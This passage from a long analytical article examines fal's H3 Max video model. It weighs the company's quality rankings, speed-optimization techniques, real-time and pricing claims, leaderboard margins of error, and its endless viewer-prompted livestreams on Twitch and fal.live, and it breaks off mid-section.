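Still, separate scores reveal problems only in the qualities they cover, and none of fal's three specifically covers sound, motion or variety. A loss of variety is particularly easy to miss, because someone comparing two clips from one prompt can't see that a model gives every prompt the same look. fal says H3's core capabilities, including synchronized sound, remain intact, but hasn't published tests that show this.

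Physical realism isn't one of the three either. Hedra, another San Francisco company that retrained H3, reported in November that its version scored 34.9 on Google DeepMind's Physics-IQ benchmark, against 30.3 for H3 Max. Hedra had trained its model for physical consistency and was advertising a retraining service, so it had reason to choose a test that favored its own work. Because it gave no score for the original H3, the result can't show whether fal's training made the physics better or worse.

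### fal's own ranking

For its main evaluation, fal compared H3 Max with 12 other video models, including the official H3 endpoint, Seedance 2.5, Kling 3, Alibaba's Wan 3.0, and Google's Gemini Omni Flash and Veo 3.1. Evaluators chose between clips on overall preference, prompt understanding and aesthetics. fal turned the votes into Bayesian Elo ratings with 95% intervals. This method starts with an assumption about how far apart the models are likely to be and adjusts it as votes come in, which keeps a few votes from producing an extreme rating.

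H3 Max came first on all three questions and, according to fal, won most of its matchups against each rival, including the original H3. Its rating on one of fal's charts is 2,080, which can't be compared with ratings on outside leaderboards. The same chart shows a price of about $0.20 for a five-second clip. This was a launch discount, and the regular price, which took effect on September 7, was twice as high.

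fal doesn't give the number of votes, which makes it hard to judge how secure these first places are. An outsider who wanted to check the ranking would also need the prompts and the clips, and would have to know who the evaluators were and whether they could tell which model had made which clip. The settings matter as well, especially for the original H3. MiniMax's service delivers 2K video by default, and fal doesn't say whether evaluators saw that or a 768p version.

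During training, fal had also used the same three criteria to compare checkpoints, and it kept changes made for speed only if H3 Max held its position in the internal evaluations. If the final study reused the prompts or evaluators from that work, fal had in effect tuned H3 Max, but not its 12 rivals, to the test. New prompts and evaluators would avoid this, but fal doesn't say whether it used them.

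Even a perfectly run comparison with the original H3 would measure only the combined effect of fal's changes. To find out how much the reinforcement learning contributed, fal would have to test a version of H3 trained on the new data without reinforcement learning, and it hasn't published such a test.

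## August 2026: how a five-second clip came to take three seconds

While fal was retraining H3, its engineers were also making the model run faster. In mid-August, the original H3 still took 74 seconds to make a five-second clip at 768p on eight Nvidia H200 processors with Hugging Face's Diffusers, a standard software library. H3 Max makes such a clip in about three seconds. The 74-second figure comes from *MiniMax-H3 on 8×H200* (2026), a report by LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, a program for running AI models.

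fal hasn't said which techniques account for the difference. But LMSYS and the vLLM project both published detailed timings of H3 around the time of fal's launch. They show how much time the usual techniques save on this model and how they affect the clips.

### The same computation in less time

Engineers can speed up a network without changing what it computes by fusing several small operations into one routine. This keeps the intermediate results on the chip, so the processor spends less time writing them to memory and reading them back. For example, before attention, H3 rescales the numbers for each token and marks the token's position in the frame and in time. In a test by LMSYS, these steps took 1,336 microseconds as separate operations and 110 as one fused routine. SGLang's fused routines and other improvements cut the time for the whole clip from 74 seconds to 40.

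In a similar comparison, vLLM (2026) reduced the time to generate a ten-second clip from 82 seconds to 57 on eight B300s, a newer Nvidia processor. The project calls the speedup lossless because it doesn't come from skipping steps or using less precise numbers. The clips can still differ slightly, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, and tiny differences can grow over 49 passes through the network.

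Both teams also split each clip across all eight processors, so each holds an eighth of the tokens. That is enough for most of the network's work, which treats each token separately. Attention is harder to split because it compares every token with all the others. H3's attention consists of 56 sets of these comparisons, called heads, that run side by side. Just before attention, the processors exchange data so that each one has all the tokens for seven of the heads, and afterwards they swap back.

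Splitting the work across processors doesn't reduce quality, apart from rounding errors, but it doesn't reduce the total work either. In the vLLM test, one ten-second clip kept eight processors busy for 57 seconds, or about 455 processor-seconds. The customer gets the clip sooner, but the host produces no more video per processor, and perhaps slightly less because the processors spend time exchanging data. Neither team reports a comparable time for a single processor, so we can't tell from their reports how close the speedup is to eightfold.

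### Fewer steps

Running the network fewer times saves the most time. An ordinary model can't just take bigger steps, because its predictions from heavy noise are blurred. In step distillation, developers train a copy of the model, called the student, to produce a sharp clip in a few large steps.

FastH3, an open accelerated version of H3, is a "student" model trained with a method called DMD2. During training, the student makes a clip in four steps, and the software adds noise to it. The original model and a second network, which learns from the student's own clips, then each estimate how to remove that noise. Where their estimates differ, the student's clips are unlike those the original would typically make, and the software adjusts the student to reduce the difference. Because the student doesn't have to copy any particular clip, it is less likely to blend several of them into a blur.

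FastH3 took 5.5 seconds to denoise a ten-second clip on eight B300s. The original H3 took 51.8 seconds on the same type of hardware, but vLLM warns against calculating an exact speed-up because the two tests used different prompts and software versions.

FastH3 took 8.7 seconds to produce the finished ten-second clip. About three seconds of that, over a third of the total, went to decoding the latents, moving the frames off the processors and packing them into a video file. The same work took less than a tenth of the total for the original H3, because denoising took much longer.

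Distillation can make difficult motion, fine detail and some of the audio worse than the original's, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *FastH3 Preview v1* (2026). That version was trained only for text-to-video. vLLM hadn't yet finished a matched quality comparison and didn't claim that the two models were equal.

### Skipping work between and within steps

A model can also keep all its steps but skip some of the work in them, because the network's results often change little from one step to the next. After four normal steps, the Cache-DiT software begins each step by running the first of H3's 52 blocks and checking how much its result has changed. If the change is small, the software reuses the stored result of the later blocks. If it's large, the software runs the whole network and stores the new result. The cautious setting never reuses results twice in a row, while the aggressive one allows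 up to three reuses in a row.

Sparse attention reduces the computation within a step. In the version LMSYS tested, the software divides the tokens into blocks of 64 and quickly estimates which blocks will influence each other most. It then fully compares only the highest-scoring quarter or fifth. The first ten steps, when much of the scene's layout takes shape, still use full attention.

LMSYS measured both methods on text-to-video clips, using SGLang on eight H200s. SSIM measures how similar each clip is to the one that the full computation makes from the same prompt and noise, with 1 meaning identical.

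| Method | 5-second clip | Similarity | 10-second clip | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full computation | 39.7 s | 1.00 | 112.4 s | 1.00 |
| Cautious reuse | 28.0 s | 0.90 | 78.3 s | 0.92 |
| Aggressive reuse | 18.1 s | 0.80 | 52.1 s | 0.81 |
| Sparse attention (a quarter of blocks) | 30.9 s | 0.80 | 77.1 s | 0.83 |
| Aggressive reuse and sparse attention (a fifth of blocks) | 14.7 s | 0.76 | 36.3 s | 0.78 |

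Sparse attention alone saved 22% of the time on the shorter clip and 31% on the longer one, where attention makes up more of the computation. In image-to-video, the fastest combination had higher similarity scores, 0.85 for five seconds and 0.91 for ten, probably because the starting picture determines much of the scene.

A clip with a lower similarity score isn't necessarily worse. If a cat walks in from the left a little earlier than in the full version, the score drops, but a viewer who sees only one of the clips wouldn't mind. A clip can also score well despite visible flaws. According to Hugging Face's *H3 Acceleration Arena*, a voting site for faster versions of H3, automatic measures miss small patches of smearing and noise that people notice at once. The site therefore relies on blind votes to compare 23 versions on 200 prompts. It includes H3 Max as a reference for quality, but the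 site hadn't published its ratings as of September 2, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *H3 Acceleration Arena* (2026).

The site's full-quality baseline runs the network 27 times, compared with 49 in the LMSYS and vLLM tests. Using the 49-run baseline instead would by itself nearly double the apparent speed-up of any four-step model, so a speed-up figure means little without the baseline's settings.

### Smaller numbers

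H3's published weights use 16 bits for each number. Rounding them to 8 bits halves the memory they take up, and recent processors can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. The rounding errors may change the clip.

On the original H3, vLLM used 8-bit numbers for most of the network's large multiplications but left attention at 16 bits. This cut memory use per processor from 87 to 53 gigabytes but made generation only 5% faster. In a separate test, using 8 bits in attention reduced the running time from 54.2 seconds to 44.8.

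The clips in the attention test differed considerably from the 16-bit versions, scoring 0.37 on LPIPS, where 0 means identical. A cautious form of sparse attention scored 0.09 and saved about four seconds. Like SSIM, LPIPS measures how much a clip has changed, not whether viewers like it less.

### What fal has disclosed

fal says its research and inference teams worked on H3 Max together. Companies often finish a model first and then look for the fastest way to run it. fal applied its speed techniques while training was still going on, so that each side could adjust to the other. fal's *MiniMax H3 Max video generator*, a later product page, goes further and says the company designed the model's "architecture" around its own inference engine. It doesn't say what changed in H3's network.

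Both training and serving ran entirely on GB200 NVL72 racks. fal says each chip delivers up to twice the performance of those it used before. If so, the new hardware would explain at most a twofold speedup over fal's older systems. fal doesn't say what hardware MiniMax's service runs on, so it is unknown how much of fal's lead over that service comes from hardware.

The launch post lists lower precision, fewer sampling steps and approximate calculations as ways to speed up a model, and warns that some of them make the output worse. It doesn't rule out that H3 Max uses them. An updated version says that step distillation traditionally aims to match the original model, while fal wanted a better one, but it doesn't make clear whether fal used distillation.

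fal's rule that an optimization must not cost H3 Max its place in the internal evaluations is a useful safeguard, but a rank can hide a loss. If H3 Max wins 60% of its comparisons with the second-best model and an optimization reduces that to 54%, it is still first. fal hasn't published results from before and after each change.

Morphic, a video service that offers H3 Max, says several machines work together on each request. fal doesn't confirm this in its descriptions of H3 Max, or give the number of steps, the precision or the number of processors per clip. Without the processor count, an outsider can't tell how much of the speed comes from less computation and how much from using more hardware at once.

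### Four speed claims

The launch material contains four different speed claims.

| Claim | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | Time to make one five-second clip | Nothing |
| 35 times | Throughput | MiniMax's official H3 endpoint |
| 15 times, on average | Speed | Models of "comparable quality" |
| 50 times | Generation speed | MiniMax H3, in Design Arena's tests |

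fal's press release says a five-second clip takes about three seconds of "wall time", the time that passes on an ordinary clock from start to finish. The updated launch post gives 2.78 seconds at 768p, against 53.20 seconds for the original H3, which makes H3 Max 19 times as fast. fal writes "180% faster", which would mean only 2.8 times as fast and is probably missing a zero.

The figure of 35 measures throughput, the amount of video a system produces in a given time. Throughput depends on how many processors the system uses and how many clips they handle at once, and fal doesn't say how it made the two endpoints comparable. If each endpoint made one clip at a time, the official one would have needed about 100 seconds per clip. That is nearly twice the 53.20 seconds given in the same post, so the two comparisons must have used different measures or conditions.

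fal bases its 15-fold claim on its own tests and doesn't list the models or settings behind the average. A week after the launch, it published a small example, *We Tested The 5 Fastest AI Video Generation Models In 2026*, in which Ozuysal (2026) gave five models on fal the same prompt for a skincare advertisement. H3 Max took 2.82 seconds, compared with 60.72 for Kling V3 Turbo Pro, 75.17 for LTX-2.5 Fast and 117.32 for Seedance 2.0 Mini, which makes it between 21 and 42 times as fast as those three.

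The comparison wasn't equal, though. Kling and LTX made 1080p video while H3 Max made 768p, and LTX's clip was a second longer. H3 Max Turbo, a faster version that fal offers at half the price, took 1.61 seconds. Denoising alone takes it 1.54 seconds, so the total almost certainly leaves out the usual prompt rewriting. If the other models' times cover the whole wait, the comparison exaggerates how much slower they were. Even so, these differences are too small to explain a gap of about a minute.

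Design Arena's figure comes from outside fal, but the launch material quotes it inconsistently. The launch post says H3 Max runs at "more than 50×" the speed of H3, while the press release says "up to 50×", which makes 50× the maximum instead of the minimum. Neither gives the underlying times. At 50×, a clip that took H3 Max three seconds would have taken H3 about 150. This is plausible for a hosted service, since Atlas Cloud measured 130 seconds for a four-second clip at 768p on its own H3 endpoint in early August.

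### When H3 Max is faster than playback

fal also describes H3 Max as faster than real time. The real-time factor, which is generation time divided by clip length, makes this easy to check. On September 8, fal timed H3 Max and Turbo at every resolution for clips of 5, 10 and 15 seconds. The table adds the real-time factors.

| Clip | H3 Max | Factor | Turbo | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480p, 5 s | 0.75 s | 0.15 | 0.44 s | 0.09 |
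| 480p, 10 s | 1.72 s | 0.17 | 1.00 s | 0.10 |
| 480p, 15 s | 3.14 s | 0.21 | 1.71 s | 0.11 |
| 768p, 5 s | 2.46 s | 0.49 | 1.54 s | 0.31 |
| 768p, 10 s | 7.55 s | 0.76 | 4.29 s | 0.43 |
| 768p, 15 s | 15.17 s | 1.01 | 8.44 s | 0.56 |
| 1080p, 5 s | 3.12 s | 0.62 | 2.33 s | 0.47 |
| 1080p, 10 s | 8.89 s | 0.89 | 6.81 s | 0.68 |
| 1080p, 15 s | 17.63 s | 1.18 | 13.56 s | 0.90 |

At 768p, H3 Max makes a five-second clip in about half its playing time, but a 15-second clip takes slightly longer to make than to play. fal acknowledges that 15-second clips are slower than playback at both 768p and 1080p. Turbo makes clips faster than they play at every setting.

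The factor rises because a clip three times as long takes about six times as long to make. Part of the network's work grows in proportion to the clip's length L, and attention grows with its square. A simple formula for the time t therefore has two parts:

t = a · L + b · L²

The 5- and 10-second times at 768p give a = 0.229 and b = 0.0526. For 15 seconds, the formula then predicts

0.229 × 15 + 0.0526 × 225 = 15.3 seconds

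The measured time was 15.17 seconds, so the formula fits well. Under the formula, the part that grows with the square of the clip's length makes up a little over half of the time for a 5-second clip and more than three-quarters for a 15-second one. H3 Max would stop being faster than playback at about 14.7 seconds. The original H3 behaves similarly, with the LMSYS time rising from 40 to 112 seconds when the clip's length doubled. The fit can't be used to identify the kind of attention fal uses, because the time for sparse attention that keeps a fixed share of the comparisons also grows with the square of the length.

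A five-second clip takes only 0.66 seconds longer to generate at 1080p than at 768p, although a 1080p frame has twice as many pixels and, by this rule, attention should need about four times as much computation. fal's developer page *MiniMax H3 Max Text to Video* explains that the model first generates the clip at 768p and then refines it.

Although the model generates video faster than it plays, viewers have to wait for the whole clip because the endpoint returns a finished file. Someone who requests a ten-second clip sees nothing for at least seven and a half seconds. A continuous stream has to deliver its first frames much sooner.

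### The wait a customer sees

The times in the table cover only denoising. fal says that queueing, prompt expansion and video encoding take additional time, though a five-second 768p clip still arrives in under three seconds.

Prompt expansion rewrites the customer's text into a fuller description. The default setting, "balanced", usually adds about a second, and "quality" can add up to 30 seconds. With the default, a five-second clip would typically take about 2.46 + 1 = 3.46 seconds before decoding and encoding. So the promise of under three seconds seems to apply only when the customer turns expansion off or the rewrite is unusually quick.

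Even without expansion, fal's total of 2.78 seconds leaves about a third of a second for everything after denoising. In vLLM's test of FastH3, decoding and packing a five-second clip took 1.6 seconds on eight B300s. fal may have found a much faster way to do this, but it hasn't published a breakdown of its time.

If prompt expansion adds one second to the formula above, the longest 768p clip that can be generated faster than it plays drops from 14.7 seconds to about 13. A queue would lower that limit further, and fal gives no typical queue times. The customer also has to download the clip. A 6.5-megabyte sample on fal's developer page takes about a second to download at 50 megabits per second.

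Artificial Analysis includes these delays when it measures generation time. It times each request from submission until it has downloaded the finished video. Its standard clip is ten seconds long at 1080p, or the closest setting a model offers. H3 Max needs 8.89 seconds to denoise such a clip, which leaves 1.11 seconds for the prompt, decoding, encoding and download if the video is to arrive within the ten seconds it takes to play.

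Outside measurements of live traffic show a longer wait. *MiniMax* (2026), a page on OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other companies' models, lists a median of 13.02 seconds from submission to completion for H3 Max. The model produces 23.4 seconds of video per minute of waiting, a real-time factor of about 2.6, so a typical OpenRouter customer waited longer for a clip than it took to play.

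This doesn't disprove fal's figures, because OpenRouter doesn't say which clip lengths, resolutions or prompt settings its customers chose, and forwarding requests through its service may add some time. Its page for the original H3 lists a median of 379.74 seconds, 29 times as long as H3 Max's, and a speed of 1.4 seconds of video per minute, about one-seventeenth of H3 Max's. The two ratios probably differ because customers asked H3 for longer clips. Many may also have chosen H3's 2K setting, which H3 Max doesn't have. H3 Max is clearly much faster than H3, but the multiple depends on what customers order.

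### What a minute of video costs

fal charges by the second of finished video. In the launch press release, fal set the price at $0.04 per second for 768p until September 7 and $0.08 after that. A minute of video would thus cost $2.40 during the promotion and $4.80 afterwards.

Customers may have paid the lower rates for longer. The product page later described a 75% discount that ended on September 14 and priced a 15-second clip at $0.30, or $1.20 per minute. The developer page lists the end date of the 50% discount as "September 31", which doesn't exist. All these pages list the same regular price of $0.08 per second. Without a discount, a minute costs $3.00 at 480p and $9.60 at 1080p, and Turbo costs half as much at every resolution.

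The regular price is low for a leading video model, but higher than fal's price for the original H3. At the end of August, fal's *MiniMax H3 vs. MiniMax H3 Max* (2026) listed H3 at $0.06 per second for 768p, so a customer who didn't mind waiting could save 25%. For 15 seconds of video at each model's closest resolution, fal charged $1.20 for H3 Max, $1.50 for Wan 3.0, $1.89 for Kling 3 and $7.10 for Seedance 2.5.

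H3 Max makes clips of up to 15 seconds, so a customer has to assemble a minute of video from several. Twelve five-second clips need about 30 seconds of denoising in total, and four 15-second clips need about 61. fal charges $4.80 for the minute either way.

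## Late August 2026: first place on two image-to-video leaderboards

H3 Max reached first place about a week before its formal launch. On August 24, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* did not yet include the model. On August 25, it ranked first on that leaderboard and on Design Arena's image-to-video leaderboard, according to *H3 Max Director*, fal's product page for a streaming version of the model. fal published its launch post at about the same time. The September 1 press release used ratings from August 26.

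### A nine-point lead on Artificial Analysis

On August 25, H3 Max had a rating of 1,201, with a 95% interval of ±11 points. The rating was based on 2,177 samples, apparently votes that included one of the model's clips. The leaderboard listed it as "MiniMax H3 Turbo (768p)", which fal says was an internal name for H3 Max. H3 Max Turbo is a separate, faster version that fal also sells.

The three closest rivals had these ratings on August 24:

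| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Samples | H3 Max's lead | Expected vote share for H3 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,192 | 1,185 to 1,199 | 15,202 | 9 | 51.3% |
| The original H3 | 1,185 | 1,176 to 1,194 | 6,555 | 16 | 52.3% |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 1,181 | 1,173 to 1,189 | 9,897 | 20 | 52.9% |

The readings are one day apart, which probably matters little. Artificial Analysis published two readings on August 24, and each of the top three ratings differed by only one point between them.

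H3 Max's own interval ran from 1,190 to 1,212. It overlapped with those of Seedance 2.0 and H3, and cleared Gemini Omni Flash's by a single point. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the lead is probably real, so it's better to calculate a margin for the lead itself. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin for the lead over Seedance is

√(11² + 7²) ≈ 13 points

H3 Max's 9-point lead over Seedance could therefore be anywhere from −4 to 22 points, and there is about a 9% chance that Seedance was the better model. The same calculation gives H3 Max a lead of 2 to 30 points over H3, which would mean that it probably improved on the original.

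The published margin of 11 points looks too small. For 2,177 independent votes, the usual formula gives a margin of about 15 points, even against evenly matched opponents. In October, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* gave H3 Max a margin of 17 points from 3,476 samples. More votes normally make the margin smaller, so Artificial Analysis was probably using a stricter calculation by then.

If H3 Max's margin of error is 15 points, its lead over H3 becomes 16 points plus or minus 17, a range that just includes zero. The chance that H3 was better is then about 3%, and the chance that Seedance was better rises to about 14%. H3 Max was still the most likely leader, but the votes didn't establish that it was ahead of Seedance.

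H3 Max kept its lead in the short term. A chart in fal's updated launch post shows it with 1,204 points, Seedance with 1,191 and H3 with 1,185. With leads this small, H3 Max would win only 52% of votes against Seedance and 53% against H3.

The two H3 models may also have competed at different resolutions. The August board listed H3 at $7.80 per minute of video, without giving a resolution. By late October, Artificial Analysis had added a separate entry for H3 at 768p, priced at $4.80 per minute. The August entry was therefore probably MiniMax's default 2K service, which generates each clip a second time to sharpen it.

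If so, H3 Max did well despite having fewer pixels. But the second pass could also have introduced faults that the 768p version of H3 didn't have. In that case, the 16-point gap would be partly due to MiniMax's 2K stage, not just fal's retraining.

### An eight-point lead over H3 on Design Arena

Design Arena rated H3 Max 1,341 and the original H3 1,333, according to fal's press release. With an eight-point lead, H3 Max would be expected to win 51.2% of votes between the two. Seedance 2.5 was rated 1,306, 35 points below H3 Max, which would be expected to win 55% of votes against it.

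Design Arena began as a site for comparing AI-generated web designs and later added images, video and sound. Design Arena's *Methodology* describes a small tournament. A user enters a prompt, and the site sends it to four randomly chosen models. The user then compares the results in pairs without knowing which model made which:

1. Model A against model B.
2. Model C against model D.
3. The two winners against each other.
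4. The two losers against each other.
5. A tie-breaker, presumably between the two models in the middle, to settle second and third place.

Each choice counts as one vote. The site fits the ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, using every vote and weighting them all equally.

The five votes this format collects from one set of clips aren't independent, because the same person judges every comparison and each clip appears in two or three of them. If H3 Max happens to make an unusually good clip, that clip can win it two votes.

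Neither fal's launch material nor the methodology gives the number of image-to-video votes or the 95% intervals. The only guide to the number of votes is the site's general rule that a model's rating is preliminary until it has enough comparisons, typically 200. A rating based on 200 votes would have a margin of nearly 50 points either way. If voters compared only H3 Max and H3, confirming an eight-point lead would take about 7,200 votes. H3 Max might have had many more than 200 votes by August 25, but without the count, its lead over H3 can't be distinguished from a tie.

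Artificial Analysis uses a curated set of prompts, at least under its December rules, while Design Arena's users write their own. H3 Max came out slightly ahead of H3 on both leaderboards despite this difference, which makes a small real advantage more likely than either result would alone.

Design Arena also has commercial ties to the industry it ranks. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimated Design Arena's revenue at $60 million a year in July 2026, mostly from AI laboratories that pay for private evaluations, data on people's preferences and launch-day benchmarking. Sacra warns that these relationships could undermine trust in the rankings unless Design Arena keeps paid work clearly separate from the public votes. There is no evidence that fal paid for its ranking or that payments change any model's score, but these ties give readers of a launch announcement a reason to want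 the vote counts.

### "In the same band" as H3

Design Arena describes the result more modestly than fal does. In the press release, it places H3 Max's performance "in the same band as MiniMax H3", and in the launch post it says H3 Max has the quality of H3 at a much higher speed. In the same post, fal says its model "meaningfully improves on the original H3" in understanding prompts and producing clips that people want to use.

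The outside ratings fit Design Arena's wording better. On both boards, H3 Max would be expected to win 51 or 52 of every 100 votes against H3. That improvement might matter to a company that makes thousands of clips, but someone who tried each model a few times probably wouldn't notice it.

fal's claim could still be true of other tasks, because the supplied picture may leave retraining less to improve in image-to-video. fal's own study, which found that H3 Max beat H3 on prompt understanding and aesthetics, asked separate questions that a single overall vote doesn't capture.

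A near-tie could also result if the work on speed made the clips slightly worse and the retraining made them better, so that the two effects almost cancelled out.

### What first place covered

H3 Max ranked first on Artificial Analysis in image-to-video with audio, one of several categories the company ranks separately. The press release names the category, but the text of fal's launch post says only that H3 Max "ranks #1 against other video models" on the two outside benchmarks.

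fal's launch material gives no outside rank for silent image-to-video. On August 24, the top five on that board were:

| Model | Silent image-to-video rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini Omni Flash | 1,365 |
| The original H3 | 1,346 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,337 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,328 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 1,325 |

Google's model had a clearer lead on the board without audio than any model had on the board with audio. If H3 Max had beaten H3 by the same 16 points without sound, its rating would have been 1,362, just short of first place. This is only an illustration, because retraining may affect picture and sound differently, but it shows that a model can rank first with audio but not without it.

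fal also gives no outside rank for text-to-video, although it launched an endpoint for it. This would have been a more direct test of the retraining, which aimed to make the model follow prompts better. The original H3 had a strong starting position there, since The Decoder had reported a higher rank for it in text-to-video than in image-to-video. Artificial Analysis may not have rated H3 Max in that category yet, or it may have ranked lower.

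On August 24, the image-to-video board with audio was also missing four strong rivals: Seedance 2.5 and FLUX 3, released in July, and Wan 3.0 and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, released in August. H3 Max therefore took first place from Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance had released in March, without being compared with its successor, Seedance 2.5. By late October, Artificial Analysis had added all four, and all but FLUX 3 were rated slightly above H3 Max.

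Design Arena's board did include Seedance 2.5 and FLUX 3, but the chart covered only models added in the last 30 days, according to a caption in the updated version of fal's post. A model added earlier might have had a higher rating and wouldn't have appeared. The press release calls the board "recent", which hints at this limit, though a reader could easily take the word to mean that the results were new.

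The launch material doesn't cite Arena, a third large voting site. On December 1, H3 Max was still not among the top 15 image-to-video models there, while the original H3 was third (Arena, 2026). The most likely explanation is that Arena hadn't rated H3 Max, since the two models are close elsewhere.

### The case for equal quality at higher speed

In its launch post, fal argues that the more interesting result is H3 Max's combination of quality and speed. It says buyers usually have to choose between a fast model and a good one, and that H3 Max "moves the frontier".

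The term comes from the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. Suppose one model makes a clip in 60 seconds and has a rating of 1,200, while another takes 20 seconds and has a rating of 1,100. Both are on the frontier because switching from one to the other means giving up either speed or quality. A third model that takes three seconds and has a rating of 1,201 would take both off the frontier.

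If its rating were 1,195, the slowest model would stay on the frontier, but few buyers would wait an extra 57 seconds for a five-point advantage. fal's argument therefore depends on H3 Max being about as good as the best models and much faster, not on it ranking first.

The fastest model on such a chart is always on the frontier, however bad its clips are, so a place there is little evidence of quality. It is more useful to ask how much worse H3 Max's clips could plausibly be than its rivals'.

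The Artificial Analysis votes can't prove that H3 Max was better than its closest rivals, but they are good evidence that it wasn't noticeably worse, at least in image-to-video with sound. With the wider margin of error of 15 points for H3 Max, its lead over Seedance 2.0 could be anywhere from −7 to 25 points. Even at −7, people would choose H3 Max in 49% of comparisons. The low end of its lead over H3 is about −1 point, which is almost an even split.

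The claim that H3 Max is faster also holds up, though how much faster depends on how and where people use it. MiniMax offers the model in its own design app and tells users to expect about 15 seconds for a five-second clip and 40 seconds for a 15-second one. The 15-second wait is five times fal's headline figure for a five-second clip. MiniMax's page doesn't explain the difference, which could come from queues, prompt rewriting or different hardware. It is still less than a third of the 53 seconds that fal measured for the original H3.

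MiniMax also markets H3 Max as a "speed-optimized" model. The company has an interest in selling both versions, and this description does not imply that fal's is better.

Measuring quality and speed on the same clips would be more convincing. If Artificial Analysis already used its current ten-second standard in August, H3 Max got its rating on clips that take 7.55 seconds to denoise at 768p, by fal's timings. That is still faster than playback, but it differs from the headline result.

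Prompt settings could create a similar mismatch, because the launch material doesn't specify which prompt-rewriting option the ranked clips used. Design Arena reported on both speed and preference, but fal quotes only Design Arena's speed multiple, without the settings used to measure it.

fal also points out that H3 Max, at $3.60 per minute, was the cheapest of the top 15 models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with audio. That figure matches neither the discounted launch price of $2.40 nor the regular price of $4.80. At the regular price, H3 Max would still have cost less than its three closest rivals, which ranged from $6.00 to $9.07, but more than the older Grok Imagine Video, at $4.20.

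The comparison also favors H3 Max because its price was for 768p, while Artificial Analysis says its price column shows the cost of a minute at 1080p. fal's regular 1080p price of $9.60 is higher than the listed prices of all three rivals, so a buyer who needed 1080p would have paid more for the speed. At 768p, H3 Max offered roughly the quality of the leading models at a lower price and with a much shorter wait.

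The H3 Acceleration Arena, a voting site for faster versions of H3, could test fal's claim more directly. It compares each version with H3 running at its full number of steps, using the same prompts, frame size and clip length. It turns off prompt rewriting and lets people vote that two clips are tied or both bad. Half of its 200 prompts specifically test sound, because speeding up a model can ruin the audio while leaving the picture intact.

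The site gives the downloadable versions the same starting noise, but it can't do this for H3 Max, which runs on fal's servers. Some differences between H3 Max's clips and H3's will therefore be due to chance, and the site treats H3 Max's published interval as a minimum. The site's ratings were still hidden at launch, so it couldn't yet confirm or contradict fal's claims.

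## Late August and September 2026: endless and viewer-directed video

H3 Max could make a short clip faster than the clip played, so a channel could run endlessly by showing one clip while the model made the next. Within days of the model's release, fal engineer Rehan Sheikh built such a channel on Twitch, according to WorkLife's *Why Fal's latest release is the next big chapter for Hollywood*, a post on a venture investor's blog. The channel showed surreal clips, which Sheikh compared to the "interdimensional television" in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*.

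fal then published code for streams of this kind. The Chinese blog 恶人笔记, in *当AI视频生成速度快于播放速度* ("When AI video generation is faster than playback"), describes the loop:

1. The program collects messages from the stream's chat.
2. A language model turns them into a prompt for the next scene.
3. H3 Max generates a few seconds of video from the prompt.
4. The program joins the new clip to the last one and sends it to the streaming site.
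5. While that clip plays, the program starts on the next.

A slower model can run the same loop, but it leaves most of the airtime without new video. SlopTV, a YouTube stream described in Latent Space's *Fal’s H3 Max Live breaks the infinite videogen barrier* (2026), ran the original H3 on two Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards. Each card took about 90 seconds to make a 15-second clip, so the pair produced a new clip about every 45 seconds, enough to fill a third of the airtime.

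### Removal from Twitch and the start of fal.live

Twitch removed fal's stream almost immediately. Accounts differ on whether a second site did the same. Latent Space names YouTube, while others name Kick, a rival of Twitch. *Ce livestream généré par IA peut durer éternellement* (Imperatrice, 2026), an August 31 article about the endless streams on the French site Numerama, is tagged Twitch and Kick but not YouTube. The tags slightly favor Kick, although they show only which sites the article discusses.

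None of these accounts gives a reason. Twitch seems unlikely to have objected to AI streams in general, because Neuro-sama, an AI-controlled character, has been on the site since December 2022. Twitch also hosted *Nothing, Forever*, an endless AI parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, and suspended it in 2023 only after its generated dialogue broke the site's rules. Twitch may have objected to something in fal's clips, or to the risk of letting strangers decide what appeared on screen, but that is a guess.

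fal also streamed on X from August 29. Viewers there typed "!prompt" and a description, and the video followed it seconds later, according to *When the Audience Writes the Script* (2026), an analysis of the business of live AI video.

By August 31, fal had its own site, fal.live. Its channels included Chaos Stream, Tiny World and Hot Mic, and viewers steered them by typing prompts into a chat, according to *MiniMax H3 Max*, a guide to the model by the software company MindStudio. After a brief pause, fal relaunched the site with a language model writing the prompts and viewers upvoting them. This gave fal more control over the audience's choices. Latent Space reports the change but doesn't say why fal made it.

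### Infinite Slop and the size of the audience

The developer Pieter Levels worked with fal on a similar channel, Infinite Slop. Viewers suggest scenes in a live chat and vote on them, and the winning prompt becomes the next clip, which the program tries to connect to the previous one. Future Tools' directory entry *Infinite Slop* (2026) mentions hundreds of simultaneous viewers, while MindStudio reports more than a thousand.

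That audience is probably too small to support a business, though it is respectable for an experiment. At fal's regular price, an hour of 768p video costs $288. *When the Audience Writes the Script* assumes that a live show earns 10 cents of gross profit per viewer per hour. At that rate, a show would need 2,880 viewers to cover the cost, and a thousand viewers would bring in $100 an hour. Levels may have paid less than the regular price, since fal was a partner in the project.

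Other endless AI shows have drawn much larger crowds, at least briefly. *Nothing, Forever* went from fewer than 10 simultaneous viewers to more than 15,000 in two days, according to Hypebeast's *AI-Generated Sitcom Livestream Based on 'Seinfeld' Is a Fever Dream*. On September 7, the American streamer N3on launched an AI version of himself on Kick, using a system from Higgsfield AI instead of H3 Max. The AI version drew more than 20,000 simultaneous viewers, and at times almost 33,000, but N3on lost 200,000 followers within hours, according to Infobae's *Streamer entrena una IA con su cara y voz* (2026).

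N3on already had a large following, so those numbers are weak evidence of how many viewers an unknown channel could attract. They also don't measure how long people stayed. A shared stream costs the same for one viewer as for 30,000, so a channel needs a large audience for hours at a time.

### How H3 Max Director keeps a stream going

fal.live runs on H3 Max Director, a version of the model for continuous video. The ordinary endpoints put each request in a queue and return a finished file. Director keeps a connection open and sends video as it makes it:

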